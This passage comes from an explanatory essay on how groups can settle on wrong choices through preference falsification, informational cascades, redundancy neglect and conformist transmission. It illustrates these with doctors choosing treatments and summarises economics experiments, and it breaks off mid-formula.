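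A newcomer who takes the statements at face value will think they favour A by more than 11 to 1, when in fact they favour neither treatment. A colleague's statement for B is as strong evidence as before, because nobody has a motive to pretend to prefer B. But a statement for A now gives odds of only 8 to 7 instead of 3 to 2, since the colleague might have said the same thing whatever he thought. The newcomer could correct for this if she knew how many people were hiding their views, but her colleagues don't tell her that.

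The economist Timur Kuran (1987, 1995) called this kind of pretence "preference falsification". In *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) explain the term as expressing the opposite of one's private position out of a desire to conform to the majority. In extreme cases, most people publicly support something that only a minority wants. Duffy and Lafky's examples include citizens of communist countries who stayed out of a revolution they privately favoured because they expected it to fail for lack of support.

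Preference falsification can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think. Typically, people believe they are in a minority when they are not. A newcomer who privately prefers B hears nine colleagues praise A, concludes that she is unusual, and praises A as well. The next newcomer then hears ten colleagues praise A. Each of them may be mistaken about what the others prefer and also mislead them by hiding her own preference.

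The best-known example is drinking at American universities. *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2026) cites a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, which found that students overestimated how much their peers liked alcohol. In a later experiment by Christine Schroeder and Prentice, students who learned their classmates' real attitudes drank about 40 percent less than students who received information about health risks. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar misperception in Saudi Arabia about support for women working outside the home. Correcting it raised women's work outside the home by 36 percent relative to a control group. These results suggest that people were acting on a mistaken idea of what others thought. They don't show exactly how the mistake arose. It could arise even if nobody lied, for example because students see people who drink at parties more often than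 those who stay in.

Orzach describes an experiment by Luca Braghieri, published in 2021, in which people's public statements were informative about their private opinions on ordinary topics but not on politically sensitive ones. A newcomer can therefore learn much less from her colleagues' agreement on a topic where they face social pressure to agree.

### Learning a fact and a preference together

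Orzach's model shows why a community may never detect the pretence, even if its members reason well and have a long record of one another's choices. People in the model act one after another, and each sees everything that earlier people did. They are trying to learn both a fact about the world and the average preference in their community.

Suppose doctors have to decide how aggressively to treat a condition. Each doctor's best choice depends on how well aggressive treatment works and on her own taste for intervention. She has some private evidence about how well it works. She also knows her own taste, which tells her a little about her colleagues' tastes because all the doctors come from the same population. She wants to choose the treatment that suits the facts and her taste, but she also wants others to think her taste is close to average.

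Her loss from an action *a* is, apart from a constant,

(a − γθ − v)² + κ(b − μ)²

Here θ is the fact, γ is how much it matters to the decision, and *v* is her own preference. The others' estimate of her preference is *b*, μ is the community's true average, and κ is the strength of her wish to seem average. This wish is only one kind of conformity. Another is the wish to match other people's actions, which Orzach notes would not prevent learning in this model, however strong it was.

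The critical strength of the wish comes from a simple case in which everyone already knows the fact and the average preference, and both are zero. Suppose that people act on a fraction *c* of their preference, so that a = cv. Others who know this will infer from an action *a* that the person's preference is a/c. The person therefore chooses *a* to minimise

(a − v)² + κ(a/c)²

The solution is a = v / (1 + κ/c²). For people to behave as the others expect, *c* must equal 1 / (1 + κ/c²), which rearranges to

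c² − c + κ = 0

The larger solution, which Orzach's assumptions select, is c = (1 + √(1 − 4κ)) / 2. People with no wish to seem average act fully on their preferences. When κ is 0.16 they act on 80 percent of them, and when it is 0.25 on half. Above 0.25 the equation has no real solution, and everyone takes the same action. The change is sudden because observers read more into small differences as people's actions get closer together. If doctors with very different tastes all treat in nearly the same way, a doctor who treats slightly more aggressively than average appears to have extreme tastes, and she can avoid this by moving only a little closer to the average.

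When people are still unsure about the fact and the average preference, they can differ more freely. A doctor who treats aggressively may have seen strong evidence that aggressive treatment works, so her colleagues can't be sure she has an unusual taste for intervention. She may also assume that her taste is fairly typical and see less need to hide it. But each informative choice makes the community more certain. Private evidence then has less influence on what people do, and an unusual choice becomes a clearer sign of an unusual preference.

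If κ is at most 0.25, people's choices keep revealing information, and the community eventually learns both the fact and the average preference. If κ is higher, everyone eventually chooses the same action whatever they know or prefer. Learning then stops for good, and the community may be wrong about both. It can't go on learning about the fact alone, because any choice that reflects a person's evidence also reflects her preference. A doctor who joins at this stage sees her colleagues in complete agreement, but she can't learn from their latest choices how well the treatment works.

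In the model, if the community's uncertainty about the fact is unrelated to its uncertainty about the average preference, announcing new evidence about the fact never gets people to reveal their views again. This is because the announcement removes the excuse that an unusual choice might reflect unusual evidence. Announcing evidence about what people prefer sometimes gets them to reveal their views, but only for a while. Orzach argues that this fits the alcohol experiment, in which information about classmates' attitudes worked better than information about health.

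This result is suggestive, but most accounts of pluralistic ignorance would also predict it, and the study didn't measure κ. The model alone also doesn't explain why students at many universities make the same mistake of overestimating how much their peers like alcohol, since a community that stops learning early could err in either direction. Orzach answers that these students see the same celebrities and television programmes, so their mistakes aren't independent.

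### When preferences change before behaviour does

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what people privately prefer, so it is hard to show that a majority has changed its mind but not its behaviour. Duffy and Lafky solved this by using payments to set people's preferences. Their experiment at the University of California, Irvine, put 288 students in 24 groups of twelve. In each of 20 periods, everyone chose X or Y and then learned how many had chosen each. At the start, all twelve preferred X. In half the groups, one more person switched permanently to preferring Y in each period after the first, so a majority preferred Y from the eighth period and everyone did from the thirteenth. In the other groups, the chance of a switch was 75 percent in each period. Each group played the game twice.

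A person who chose their preferred option earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group that made the same choice. A person who chose the other option earned $3 multiplied by that share in groups with low pressure to conform, and $6.43 multiplied by that share in groups with high pressure. If everyone in a high-pressure group comes to prefer Y but still chooses X, each person earns $6.43. They would each earn $9 if they all switched, but anyone who switches alone earns only 75 cents.

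In low-pressure groups, people who preferred Y chose it nearly 90 percent of the time. In high-pressure groups, they chose it 67 percent of the time when preferences changed on a fixed schedule and 50 percent when they changed by chance. Most high-pressure groups still moved to Y, but they started later and then moved fast. In the second game, once a quarter of a high-pressure group had chosen Y, the rest usually followed within one or two periods, compared with about four in low-pressure groups. An outsider watching a high-pressure group would have seen almost everyone choose X until shortly before the group switched to Y.

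Two of the twelve high-pressure groups kept choosing X almost without exception through both games, even in periods when all twelve members preferred Y. This is lock-in in the strict sense, because nobody in those groups would have chosen X on their own, although neither option was true or false. The two groups also account for part of the average delay. When Duffy and Lafky excluded them, high-pressure groups whose preferences changed by chance no longer started switching to Y significantly later than comparable low-pressure groups.

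All of this could happen without pluralistic ignorance. In the groups with a fixed schedule, anyone could work out exactly how many people preferred Y, and one of those groups still got stuck. Uncertainty didn't slow the change either, once Duffy and Lafky accounted for how many people had actually switched preference. However, their participants knew the odds of a switch, and most newcomers know less than that about their colleagues. In a similar experiment by David Smerdon and colleagues, where people had less information about what others preferred, uncertainty made a bad norm more likely to last.

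## Informational cascades and how they differ from conformity

A group can settle on the wrong answer even if all its members are honest, reason well and don't care what the others think of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues reached this result in the 1992 paper that introduced informational cascades, and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) reached it independently.

### The model, person by person

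Suppose doctors choose one after another between treatments A and B, which are initially equally likely to be the better one. Each doctor has one piece of private evidence, which economists call a signal. It points to the better treatment 70 percent of the time, independently of the other doctors' signals, so on its own it gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, in favor of the treatment it points to. Each doctor sees what everyone before her chose, but not their signals, and wants only to pick the better treatment. If the earlier choices and her own signal together favor neither treatment, she follows her signal.

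Doctor 1 has only her signal. If it favours A, she chooses A, and everyone who sees this knows what her signal was.

Doctor 2 also chooses A if her signal favours A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel out, so she breaks the tie by following her own and chooses B. Her choice therefore reveals her signal too.

If both chose A, Doctor 3 knows that two signals favour A, which gives odds of 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44 to 1. A signal for B would reduce these odds to 2.33 to 1, still in favour of A. She therefore chooses A whatever her own signal, and a cascade has started. If the first two doctors disagreed, their signals cancel out and Doctor 3 is in the same position as Doctor 1 was.

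After three choices of A, Doctor 4 can work out that Doctor 3 would have chosen A in any case, so she has the same evidence from others as Doctor 3 had. She also chooses A, and so does everyone after her.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one treatment leads by two. The order of the signals can determine which treatment people adopt. If the first four signals favour A, A, B and B, everyone chooses A, but if the same four arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone chooses B.

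A large majority may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a newcomer finds nine colleagues using A and three using B. If the twelve had judged independently with 70 percent accuracy, their lead of six would give odds of about 161 to 1 for A. If they chose in sequence, as in the model, a split of nine to three arises only if the first three pairs of doctors disagreed, the next two doctors both chose A, and the last four followed. The odds are then only 5.44 to 1.

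Banerjee illustrates the problem with two restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each also has a private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's choice, so she goes by the 51 percent chance and chooses A too. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all hundred people end up at A. If she had followed her own signal, everyone after her would have gone to B.

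If the hundred people arrived in random order, the crowd would wrongly settle on A only when the one person with the signal for A came first, which would happen one time in a hundred. Wrong cascades are much more common when the signals are less one-sided.

### How often a cascade is wrong

To find the probability of a wrong cascade, take the doctors two at a time. The chance that both doctors in a pair have signals for the better treatment is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that both have signals for the worse one is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that they disagree is the remaining 0.42. After a disagreement the evidence is balanced again, and the next pair starts afresh. A wrong cascade can therefore start with the first pair, with the second pair after one disagreement, with the third after two, and so on:

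0.09 + 0.42 × 0.09 + 0.42² × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.155

About 16 percent of cascades are therefore wrong. If signals are right with probability *p*, the share of wrong cascades is (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Each pair of choices has a 0.58 chance of starting a cascade, so on average a cascade starts after about 3.4 choices (1/0.58, or about 1.72, pairs). Only about 1 percent of groups would still be without a cascade after ten choices.

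These results assume that undecided people follow their own signals, as they do in Banerjee's model and in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. In the 1992 cascade paper, they toss a coin instead, so their choices reveal less about their signals and more cascades settle on the wrong choice.

| Accuracy of each signal | Wrong cascades if undecided people follow their own signal | Wrong cascades if undecided people toss a coin | Average choices before a cascade, if undecided people follow their own signal |
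|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 37% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 16% | 25% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 6% | 14% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1% | 6% | 2.4 |

A doctor in a cascade does better than she would alone. If each doctor's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, a doctor in a cascade is right about 84 percent of the time, roughly as often as the majority of five independent doctors. But she would do no better if ten thousand doctors had chosen before her, whereas the majority of 101 independent doctors would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

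A slightly better-informed leader can make a group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Doctor 1's signal is right 71 percent of the time and the other doctors' signals 70 percent. Doctor 2 then follows Doctor 1 even when her own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after her. The whole department is right only 71 percent of the time because it is using one doctor's evidence.

### Why new evidence can break a cascade

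The doctors in a cascade have no reason to become more confident as it grows, because the earlier choices give odds of 5.44 to 1 for A however many doctors have joined. A doctor whose own signal also favours A should put the chance that A is better at 93 percent, and one whose signal favours B should put it at 70 percent.

If a journal then publishes a trial that favours B and is as reliable as one private signal, the odds for A fall from 5.44:1 to 2.33:1. A doctor whose own signal favours B now finds the evidence evenly balanced, so she follows her signal and chooses B. The trial ends the cascade even if a thousand doctors have already joined it. In the coin-tossing version, evidence worth just over 1.3:1 would be enough, because Doctor 2 may have chosen A by coin toss.

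The department may still return to A after the trial. If B is better, the next doctor has a 70 percent chance of a signal for B, which would balance the evidence, and from there the department settles on B about 84 percent of the time. The trial therefore leads to a correct cascade with probability 0.7 × 0.845, or about 59 percent. If A is better and the trial is misleading, the chance of switching to a cascade on B is 0.3 × 0.155, or about 5 percent. New evidence is much more likely to correct a wrong cascade than to overturn a correct one.

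Cascades are more likely to be correct when public evidence arrives repeatedly. In an example where each person's private signal is correct 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time if no public evidence arrives. This rises to 86 percent if one public signal arrives per thousand people on average, and to 98 percent if ten do. By contrast, groups held together by penalties or a wish to conform usually become harder to change as more people join.

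Public evidence can make wrong cascades more common if it arrives before anyone has chosen. Suppose the doctors all start with a hint that A is 51 percent likely to be better, as in Banerjee's restaurant example. A single choice of A is then enough to start a cascade. If each doctor's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, the share of wrong cascades rises from about 16 to 24 percent, even though every doctor has slightly more information than before.

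Real cases are harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. They may have learned this from eating the corn, although a cascade could also collapse that quickly.

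### When some private evidence is very strong

In the main example, no doctor has a signal stronger than 2.33 to 1. Smith and Sørensen showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) that wrong cascades can last because of this limit. Signals are bounded if they have a maximum strength. They are unbounded if, for any odds, there is some chance of a stronger signal in either direction.

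Here is an example of each, from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Let the signal be a number *s* between 0 and 1, with higher numbers favouring A. Suppose its probability density is 1/2 + s if A is better and 3/2 − s if B is better. The likelihood ratio for A is then

(1/2 + s) / (3/2 − s)

This ratio always lies between 1/3 and 3, so the signals are bounded. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s instead, the likelihood ratio is s / (1 − s), which can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero, so the signals are unbounded.

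With unbounded signals, a wrong majority can't last forever. Suppose B is better, but earlier choices give odds of 50 to 1 for A. A doctor will choose B only if her own signal favours it by more than 50 to 1. With the densities 2s and 2 − 2s, about 4 percent of doctors receive such a signal when B is better, compared with 0.04 percent when A is. One doctor's choice of B is evidence of about 101 to 1 for B, which turns the odds from 50 to 1 for A into about 2 to 1 for B. As long as the majority is wrong, a doctor will eventually receive a signal strong enough to make her leave it, and later doctors will infer from her choice that her signal strongly favoured B.

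The survey reports a result by Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) about the average wait until someone first makes the correct choice. Let F(q) be the probability that a doctor's confidence in the better treatment, based on her signal alone, is at most *q*. The average wait is finite only if the integral of 1 / (1 − F(q)) from *q* = 0 to 1 is finite. With the unbounded signals above, F(q) = q², so the integral is infinite. Someone is certain to make the correct choice eventually, but very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite.

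Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish strong signals that are extremely rare from ones that never occur. For a hospital department, this distinction matters less than how often a doctor has evidence strong enough to go against the majority. If that happens once in fifty years and the majority has settled on the wrong treatment, most doctors in the department will use it for their whole careers.

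When signals are unbounded, no cascade can start, because a strong enough signal could always change someone's mind. But a herd, which in these models means an endless run of identical choices, still eventually forms on the correct option.

People can herd on a choice, even the wrong one, without a cascade if their signals are bounded but vary continuously. Each person then has some chance of breaking away, but this chance shrinks so quickly that eventually nobody does. Economists call this a limit cascade. Someone who sees only the choices can't distinguish it from an ordinary cascade.

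Smith and Sørensen also found that when people want different things, a group can stop learning without ever agreeing. If some doctors prefer aggressive treatment and others prefer caution, a colleague's choice may reflect her evidence or her taste. The group can reach a point where the share of doctors choosing each treatment would be the same whichever treatment works better. Doctors then keep using their own evidence and keep disagreeing, but they learn nothing from each other's choices. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

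### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in an experiment, reported in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns, without knowing which one, and they took turns publicly predicting which urn was being used. They earned money for correct predictions. Cascades formed in most cases where the early predictions favoured one urn strongly enough that later participants should have ignored their own draws.

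A desire to agree could also explain why participants followed the early predictions, although their pay depended on being right. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the result and also observed cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

Behavior in longer sequences fit the theory less closely. Goeree and colleagues explain the self-correcting cascades in their experiment with a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people sometimes make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, and they take into account that others do the same.

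The cascade on A shows why such mistakes help. A doctor whose signal favours B thinks A has a 70 percent chance of being better, so choosing B would be a fairly small mistake. A doctor whose signal favours A puts the chance at 93 percent, so choosing B would be a larger one. Suppose doctors with signals for B break away 20 percent of the time and doctors with signals for A only 2 percent of the time. If A is the worse treatment, 70 percent of doctors have signals for B, and 14.6 percent of all doctors break away. If A is the better treatment, only 7.4 percent do. Doctors therefore break away from a wrong cascade about twice as often as from a right one, so each doctor who does gives the others evidence of about 2 to 1 for B.

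People who stay with the majority also provide a little evidence, because they could have left it. If these rates stayed the same, ten more choices of A would together provide about as much evidence as one private signal. A long cascade would therefore be harder to overturn than a short one, unlike in the original model.

Goeree and colleagues also found that participants gave their private signals too much weight. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) examined this tendency in data from 13 experiments. When the evidence from others was strong enough to justify going against their own signals, participants usually followed their signals anyway. The average participant went against her signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although the correct threshold is 1 to 1.

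Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper that its method exaggerates the bias. Weizsäcker worked out when people should have followed others from how often each option turned out to be correct in the data. These frequencies vary by chance, particularly in situations that came up only a few times. But the experimenters had told participants the true accuracy of their signals. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to simulated players who understood their evidence perfectly but sometimes made mistakes, it wrongly classified them as biased too.

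They then applied the true accuracies to a dataset of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, about 95 percent of which overlapped with Weizsäcker's. In this analysis, participants went against their own signals once the chance that those signals were wrong reached about 61 percent, compared with 68 percent in the original. They followed others 60 percent of the time when they should have, up from 44 percent in the original, and followed their own signals 92 percent of the time when they should have. Their mistakes also cost them fairly little. When they should have followed others, they still earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned them.

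The bias therefore remains after the correction but is smaller. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 observations, March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer found hardly any bias.

Even a small bias towards one's own signal can help the group, though it harms the person who has it. Suppose signals are right 60 percent of the time. If one option leads by two and a person's signal favours the other, the odds are 1.5 to 1 that her signal is wrong. She should follow the majority, but someone who needs odds of 1.6 or 2 to 1 to switch will stick to her signal. If everyone does this and knows that the others do, a cascade starts only at a lead of three. Reaching that lead takes about eight choices on average instead of four, and the chance that the cascade is wrong falls from 31 to 23 percent.

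### When seeing others' choices helps

The cascade model gives each person one signal and one choice. In a hospital, doctors keep seeing patients and can change their minds. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, studied a situation closer to the hospital's, with 606 participants. In most sessions they played in groups of eight. Each group had an urn of ten balls, either six red and four green or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, everyone guessed the majority colour and then saw a new draw from the urn. Participants were paid for one round chosen at random at the end, $20 if their guess was correct and $5 if it was wrong.

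In one condition, participants saw every ball that anyone in their group had drawn. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, so perfect reasoners would have ignored them, and people might have copied each other's errors. But the share of correct guesses was on average 5 percent higher when participants could see the guesses.

People who saw others' guesses as well as the balls benefited mainly when the count of red and green balls was close. Then 79 percent chose the colour that had come up more often, compared with 73 percent of those who saw only the balls. When one colour was clearly ahead, they paid little attention to what others guessed. Since many people made mistakes in judging the evidence from the balls, the group's guesses let each person check her own judgement.

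In another pair of conditions, the draws were private. Participants who saw their own draws and the others' guesses did better than those who saw only their own draws. By round 13 they were more accurate than people working alone were in round 20. However, they did worse than groups who could see all the draws, and groups of eight learned no faster than groups of four. This is another example of the information externality, since people's guesses revealed some of what they knew, but much less than the draws would have.

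These results don't contradict the cascade model, because new evidence arrived in every round and people could revise their guesses. But they show that copying can help even when everyone has the same evidence, if some people interpret it better than others. This benefit may depend on having enough people to copy. Agranov and colleagues note that a similar experiment with pairs, by Evdokimov and Garfagnini, found no significant benefit from seeing the other person's guesses.

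### Treating copied choices as independent

The doctors in the cascade model know that later choices of A are only copies. People who don't realise this will be too confident in the majority, a mistake economists call redundancy neglect. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied it in a model where, according to Agranov and colleagues, people assume that others act only on their own private signals.

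The mistake matters most when people state exactly how confident they are, instead of just choosing A or B. Good reasoners would then never fall into a cascade, because each person's statement would reveal her signal. To see what happens with redundancy neglect, count each signal for A as +1 and each signal for B as −1, so that a total of 2 means odds of 2.33² to 1 for A. Doctor *n* adds her own signal to everything the earlier doctors have stated, although those statements already include one another. Her total is

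sₙ + sₙ₋₁ + 2sₙ₋₂ + 4sₙ₋₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻² s₁

With redundancy neglect, the nth doctor counts the first doctor's signal 2ⁿ⁻² times. Suppose A is better, but the first two signals favour B and the next three favour A. The correct running totals (A signals minus B signals) are −1, −2, −1, 0 and +1, so after five signals the evidence favours A by 2.33 to 1. With redundancy neglect, the totals are −1, −2, −2, −4 and −8. The fifth doctor therefore believes B is better by almost 900 to 1, even though most of the signals, including her own, favour A.

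When people can only choose A or B, redundancy neglect may not change their choices. A doctor who sees twelve colleagues choose A in a row will follow them whether she counts two signals or twelve. But if she counts twelve, she will think the odds for A are about 26,000 to 1 instead of 5.44 to 1, and a new trial that should have ended the cascade will barely change her belief. How fragile a cascade is therefore depends on whether people know how little evidence is behind it.

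Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested how well people understand this in a 2018 experiment that Agranov and colleagues describe. Participants moved one at a time in one version and in groups of four in the other, with each group seeing what earlier groups had done. The group version is harder. Suppose everyone states their exact total. Each of the second group's four statements then includes all of the first group's evidence, so adding them up counts that evidence four times. To correct for this, someone in the third group must subtract the first group's statements three times, which means moving away from what those people said. Participants rarely did this. On average, they would have done better to rely only on their own signals.

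Angrisani and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment comparing redundancy neglect with another possible error, overconfidence in one's own signal. Participants took turns stating their beliefs on a continuous scale, which makes the two errors easier to distinguish. Redundancy neglect leads people to give too much weight to the earliest participants, while overconfidence leads them to give too little weight to everyone else. The results fitted overconfidence and not redundancy neglect.

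The two experiments may not conflict. When people speak one at a time, the latest statement can already sum up the earlier ones, so a person can avoid double counting by paying most attention to it. This does not work when four people speak at once. A newcomer to a department is usually closer to the second situation, since she meets many colleagues at about the same time and seldom knows who persuaded whom. She may therefore overcount their agreement, as readers did in Yousif and colleagues' experiment when several articles cited the same expert.

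### Conformity, herding and cascades compared

A doctor in a cascade is conforming under informational influence, because she treats the majority's choices as evidence. But people also conform outside cascades. Some follow the majority even though strong enough private evidence could still change their choice, and others only want to avoid an argument.

| | Conformity | Herding | Informational cascade |
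|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A person takes the majority view as evidence, or wants approval | People make the same choice after observing one another, for any reason | Earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have |
| Use of private evidence | She may weigh it against the majority view, or hide it | It may still affect choices, and strong contrary evidence can end the run | It changes her confidence but not her choice |
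| Match between belief and action | They usually match under informational influence, but may differ under normative influence | Depends on why people make the same choice | They match, since she thinks the option she chooses is more likely to be better |
| Response to new evidence | Under informational influence, belief and action can both change; under normative influence, action may not change until others change theirs | Depends on why people make the same choice | Modest public evidence can end it, if people know how few of the choices were independent |

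## How many majority-followers it takes to lock in an error

The doctors in the cascade model all reason the same way, but in a real department some newcomers weigh the trials themselves and others adopt whatever most of their colleagues prescribe. Whether the department can get stuck on the worse treatment depends on how many newcomers follow the majority and exactly how they do so.

### Influence curves

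Suppose doctors join a department one at a time and choose between treatments A and B, and B is better. Let *x* be the share of earlier doctors who chose A, and f(x) the probability that the next doctor chooses A. The graph of f(x) is the influence curve. It averages over everyone who might join next, so it can describe a department whose members respond to their colleagues very differently.

Comparing the curve with the diagonal line y = x shows where the department is heading. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 80 percent of earlier people chose A, but the next person has only a 60 percent chance of choosing it. Here the curve is below the diagonal, so A's share tends to fall. This makes the next person even less likely to choose A, and the share keeps falling until it equals the probability of choosing A. If the curve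 is above the diagonal, A's share tends to rise.

Where the curve crosses the diagonal, newcomers choose A as often as earlier doctors did. A's share at that point is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, going left to right. If chance then pushes the share slightly above the crossing, newcomers choose A less often than the new share, and it falls back. The share is unstable if the curve crosses the other way, because newcomers respond to a small increase by choosing A even more often, so the share keeps rising.

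Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved in 1980 that the share in such a process eventually settles, and that it can settle only where the curve crosses the diagonal. It has some chance of settling at each stable crossing. If a curve has two stable crossings, two departments with the same curve can end up with different majorities because different people happened to join first. W. Brian Arthur used the same approach in 1989 to explain how early accidents can decide which of two competing technologies wins.

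These results apply to a growing tally that still counts doctors who have left. In a small department with staff turnover, chance can eventually move the group from one stable share to another.

### Three ways to follow others

The simplest way to follow is to copy one colleague picked at random. Then f(x) = x, so the curve lies on the diagonal and chance determines where the share settles. If the department starts with one doctor using each treatment, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

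The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled a stronger tendency, conformist transmission, in the 1980s. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on cultural evolution, works through a version in which each newcomer looks at three randomly chosen people. She adopts A for certain if all three have it, with probability 2/3 + D/3 if two do, and with probability 1/3 − D/3 if only one does. D measures how strongly she conforms. At D = 0 she copies one of the three at random, and at D = 1 she always sides with the majority of the three.

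If a share *p* of the group has A, the three role models all have it with probability p³. Exactly two have it with probability 3p²(1 − p), and exactly one with probability 3p(1 − p)². The share among the newcomers is therefore

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last term is positive when A has more than half the group and negative when it has less. If 70 percent of the group has A, 78 percent of newcomers adopt it when D is 1, and 71 percent when D is 0.1. The term never shifts adoption by more than about ten percentage points, but its effect accumulates. Shares of 0 and 100 percent are stable, and 50 percent is unstable. In *Model 5*, where each generation replaces the one before, A starts at 51 percent with D at only 0.1 and takes over completely within 150 generations.

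Majority-followers adopt whichever treatment leads in the whole department. If all newcomers are majority-followers, f(x) is 0 when A's share of the department is below half and 1 when it is above half.

The differences between these rules matter most when followers mix with evidence-evaluators, who decide on private evidence alone. Suppose a share *c* of newcomers follow others, and the rest are evidence-evaluators who pick the better treatment 70 percent of the time. They therefore choose A, the worse one, 30 percent of the time. If each follower copies one random colleague, the curve is

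f(x) = 0.3(1 − c) + cx

This line crosses the diagonal only at x = 0.3, for any *c* below 1. Even if 90 percent of newcomers copy, the better treatment eventually reaches the same 70 percent share in the department as it would if nobody copied. But the correction can be extremely slow. With 90 percent copying, the total number of choices must grow about a thousandfold to halve an early excess in A's share.

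Followers can lock in an error only if they adopt the majority view at a higher rate than the share of people who already hold it. The table shows how many followers this takes if each one asks a random set of colleagues and adopts the answer most of them give.

| Colleagues each follower asks | Share of followers above which the worse treatment can keep a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | It can't, unless everyone follows |
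| 3 | 83% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 43% |
| The whole department | 29% |

The threshold falls because larger samples reveal narrower leads. If 55 percent of a large department uses A, a newcomer who asks three colleagues chooses A about 57 percent of the time, while one who knows the full tally always chooses A. If the majority is usually right, it makes sense for each newcomer to ask more people, but this also allows fewer followers to keep a wrong majority in place.

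### Which rule people use

*Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment designed to measure D. Seventy students in Zurich repeatedly chose between a red and a blue technology. Payoffs were random, but one colour paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Thirty of the students saw what they earned after each choice. The other forty saw only how many of the five experienced players in their group had just chosen each colour. They chose privately, so they had little reason to seek approval.

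Afterwards, 28 of the 40 said they had tended to choose the majority's colour. Their choices fitted conformist transmission closely, with a D of about 0.38. Someone with this D behaves as if she follows the majority 38 percent of the time and copies one random role model the rest of the time. She would choose red about 75 percent of the time when three of the five players chose it, and about 25 percent when only two did. The other 12 hardly responded to how many players chose each colour.

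Students who conformed more also earned more, because the experienced players were learning. The share of experienced players who chose the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points over each block of 25 rounds. The majority was never a bad guide on average, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped following one that was usually wrong. Individual estimates of D also varied a lot and didn't fall into two clear groups, so dividing people into followers and everyone else is partly a simplification.

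Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested whether the strength of conformity depends on the number of options, how much the choice matters, how accurately people can copy, and group size. In some conditions, people relied more on others and had a stronger conformist bias, so 0.38 is not a fixed feature of human psychology.

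A tendency to conform may have helped people who moved. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd cite Boyd and Richerson's earlier result that adopting a society's most common behaviour can be adaptive when conditions differ from place to place. A migrant who does what most locals do benefits from what the locals have learned about conditions there.

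### When lock-in is possible

Gelastopoulos and colleagues call option A less appealing if people choose it at most half the time when the two options are equally popular. They prove two theorems about when such an option can keep a majority permanently.

The first theorem is that lock-in is possible exactly when the influence curve enters the region y > x > 0.5, meaning that some majority for A makes newcomers choose A at an even higher rate. Suppose A has 60 percent and newcomers would choose it 65 percent of the time. Its share then tends to rise, but not all the way to 100 percent, because the model assumes that newcomers always have some chance of choosing B. The curve must therefore cross back below the diagonal somewhere between 60 and 100 percent, and that crossing is a stable majority share for A.

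If the curve never enters this region, every majority for A leads newcomers to choose A less often than earlier people did, so the majority shrinks until it disappears. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives an example in which 15 percent of people would choose A on their own, but 95 percent of the first people happen to choose it. If social influence moves the next people halfway from 15 to 95 percent, 55 percent of them choose A. Even with this large effect, A's total share falls to 75 percent once as many new people as old ones have chosen. Later people therefore see a weaker majority, and A eventually loses its lead.

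The second theorem concerns what happens at the halfway point. If some people care only about which option is ahead, the probability of choosing A jumps as A takes the lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the size of this jump, M, the marginal majority effect. They split the curve into a part g(x), which is continuous at one half, and the jump:

f(x) = g(x) + (M/2) × u(x)

Here u(x) is 1 if A is ahead, −1 if it is behind and 0 if the options are tied. The difference in inherent appeal, *d*, is the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A when the options are tied:

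d = 1 − 2g(0.5)

If M is greater than *d*, lock-in is always possible. When A's share is just above one half, the probability of choosing A is g(0.5) + M/2, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when M > 1 − 2g(0.5) = *d*. The curve therefore lies above the diagonal as soon as A takes the lead, which puts it in the region the first theorem requires.

Lock-in can also happen without a jump. Gelastopoulos and colleagues give the example of the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped function:

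f(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + d)/(1 − d)) × e^(b(1 − 2x)))

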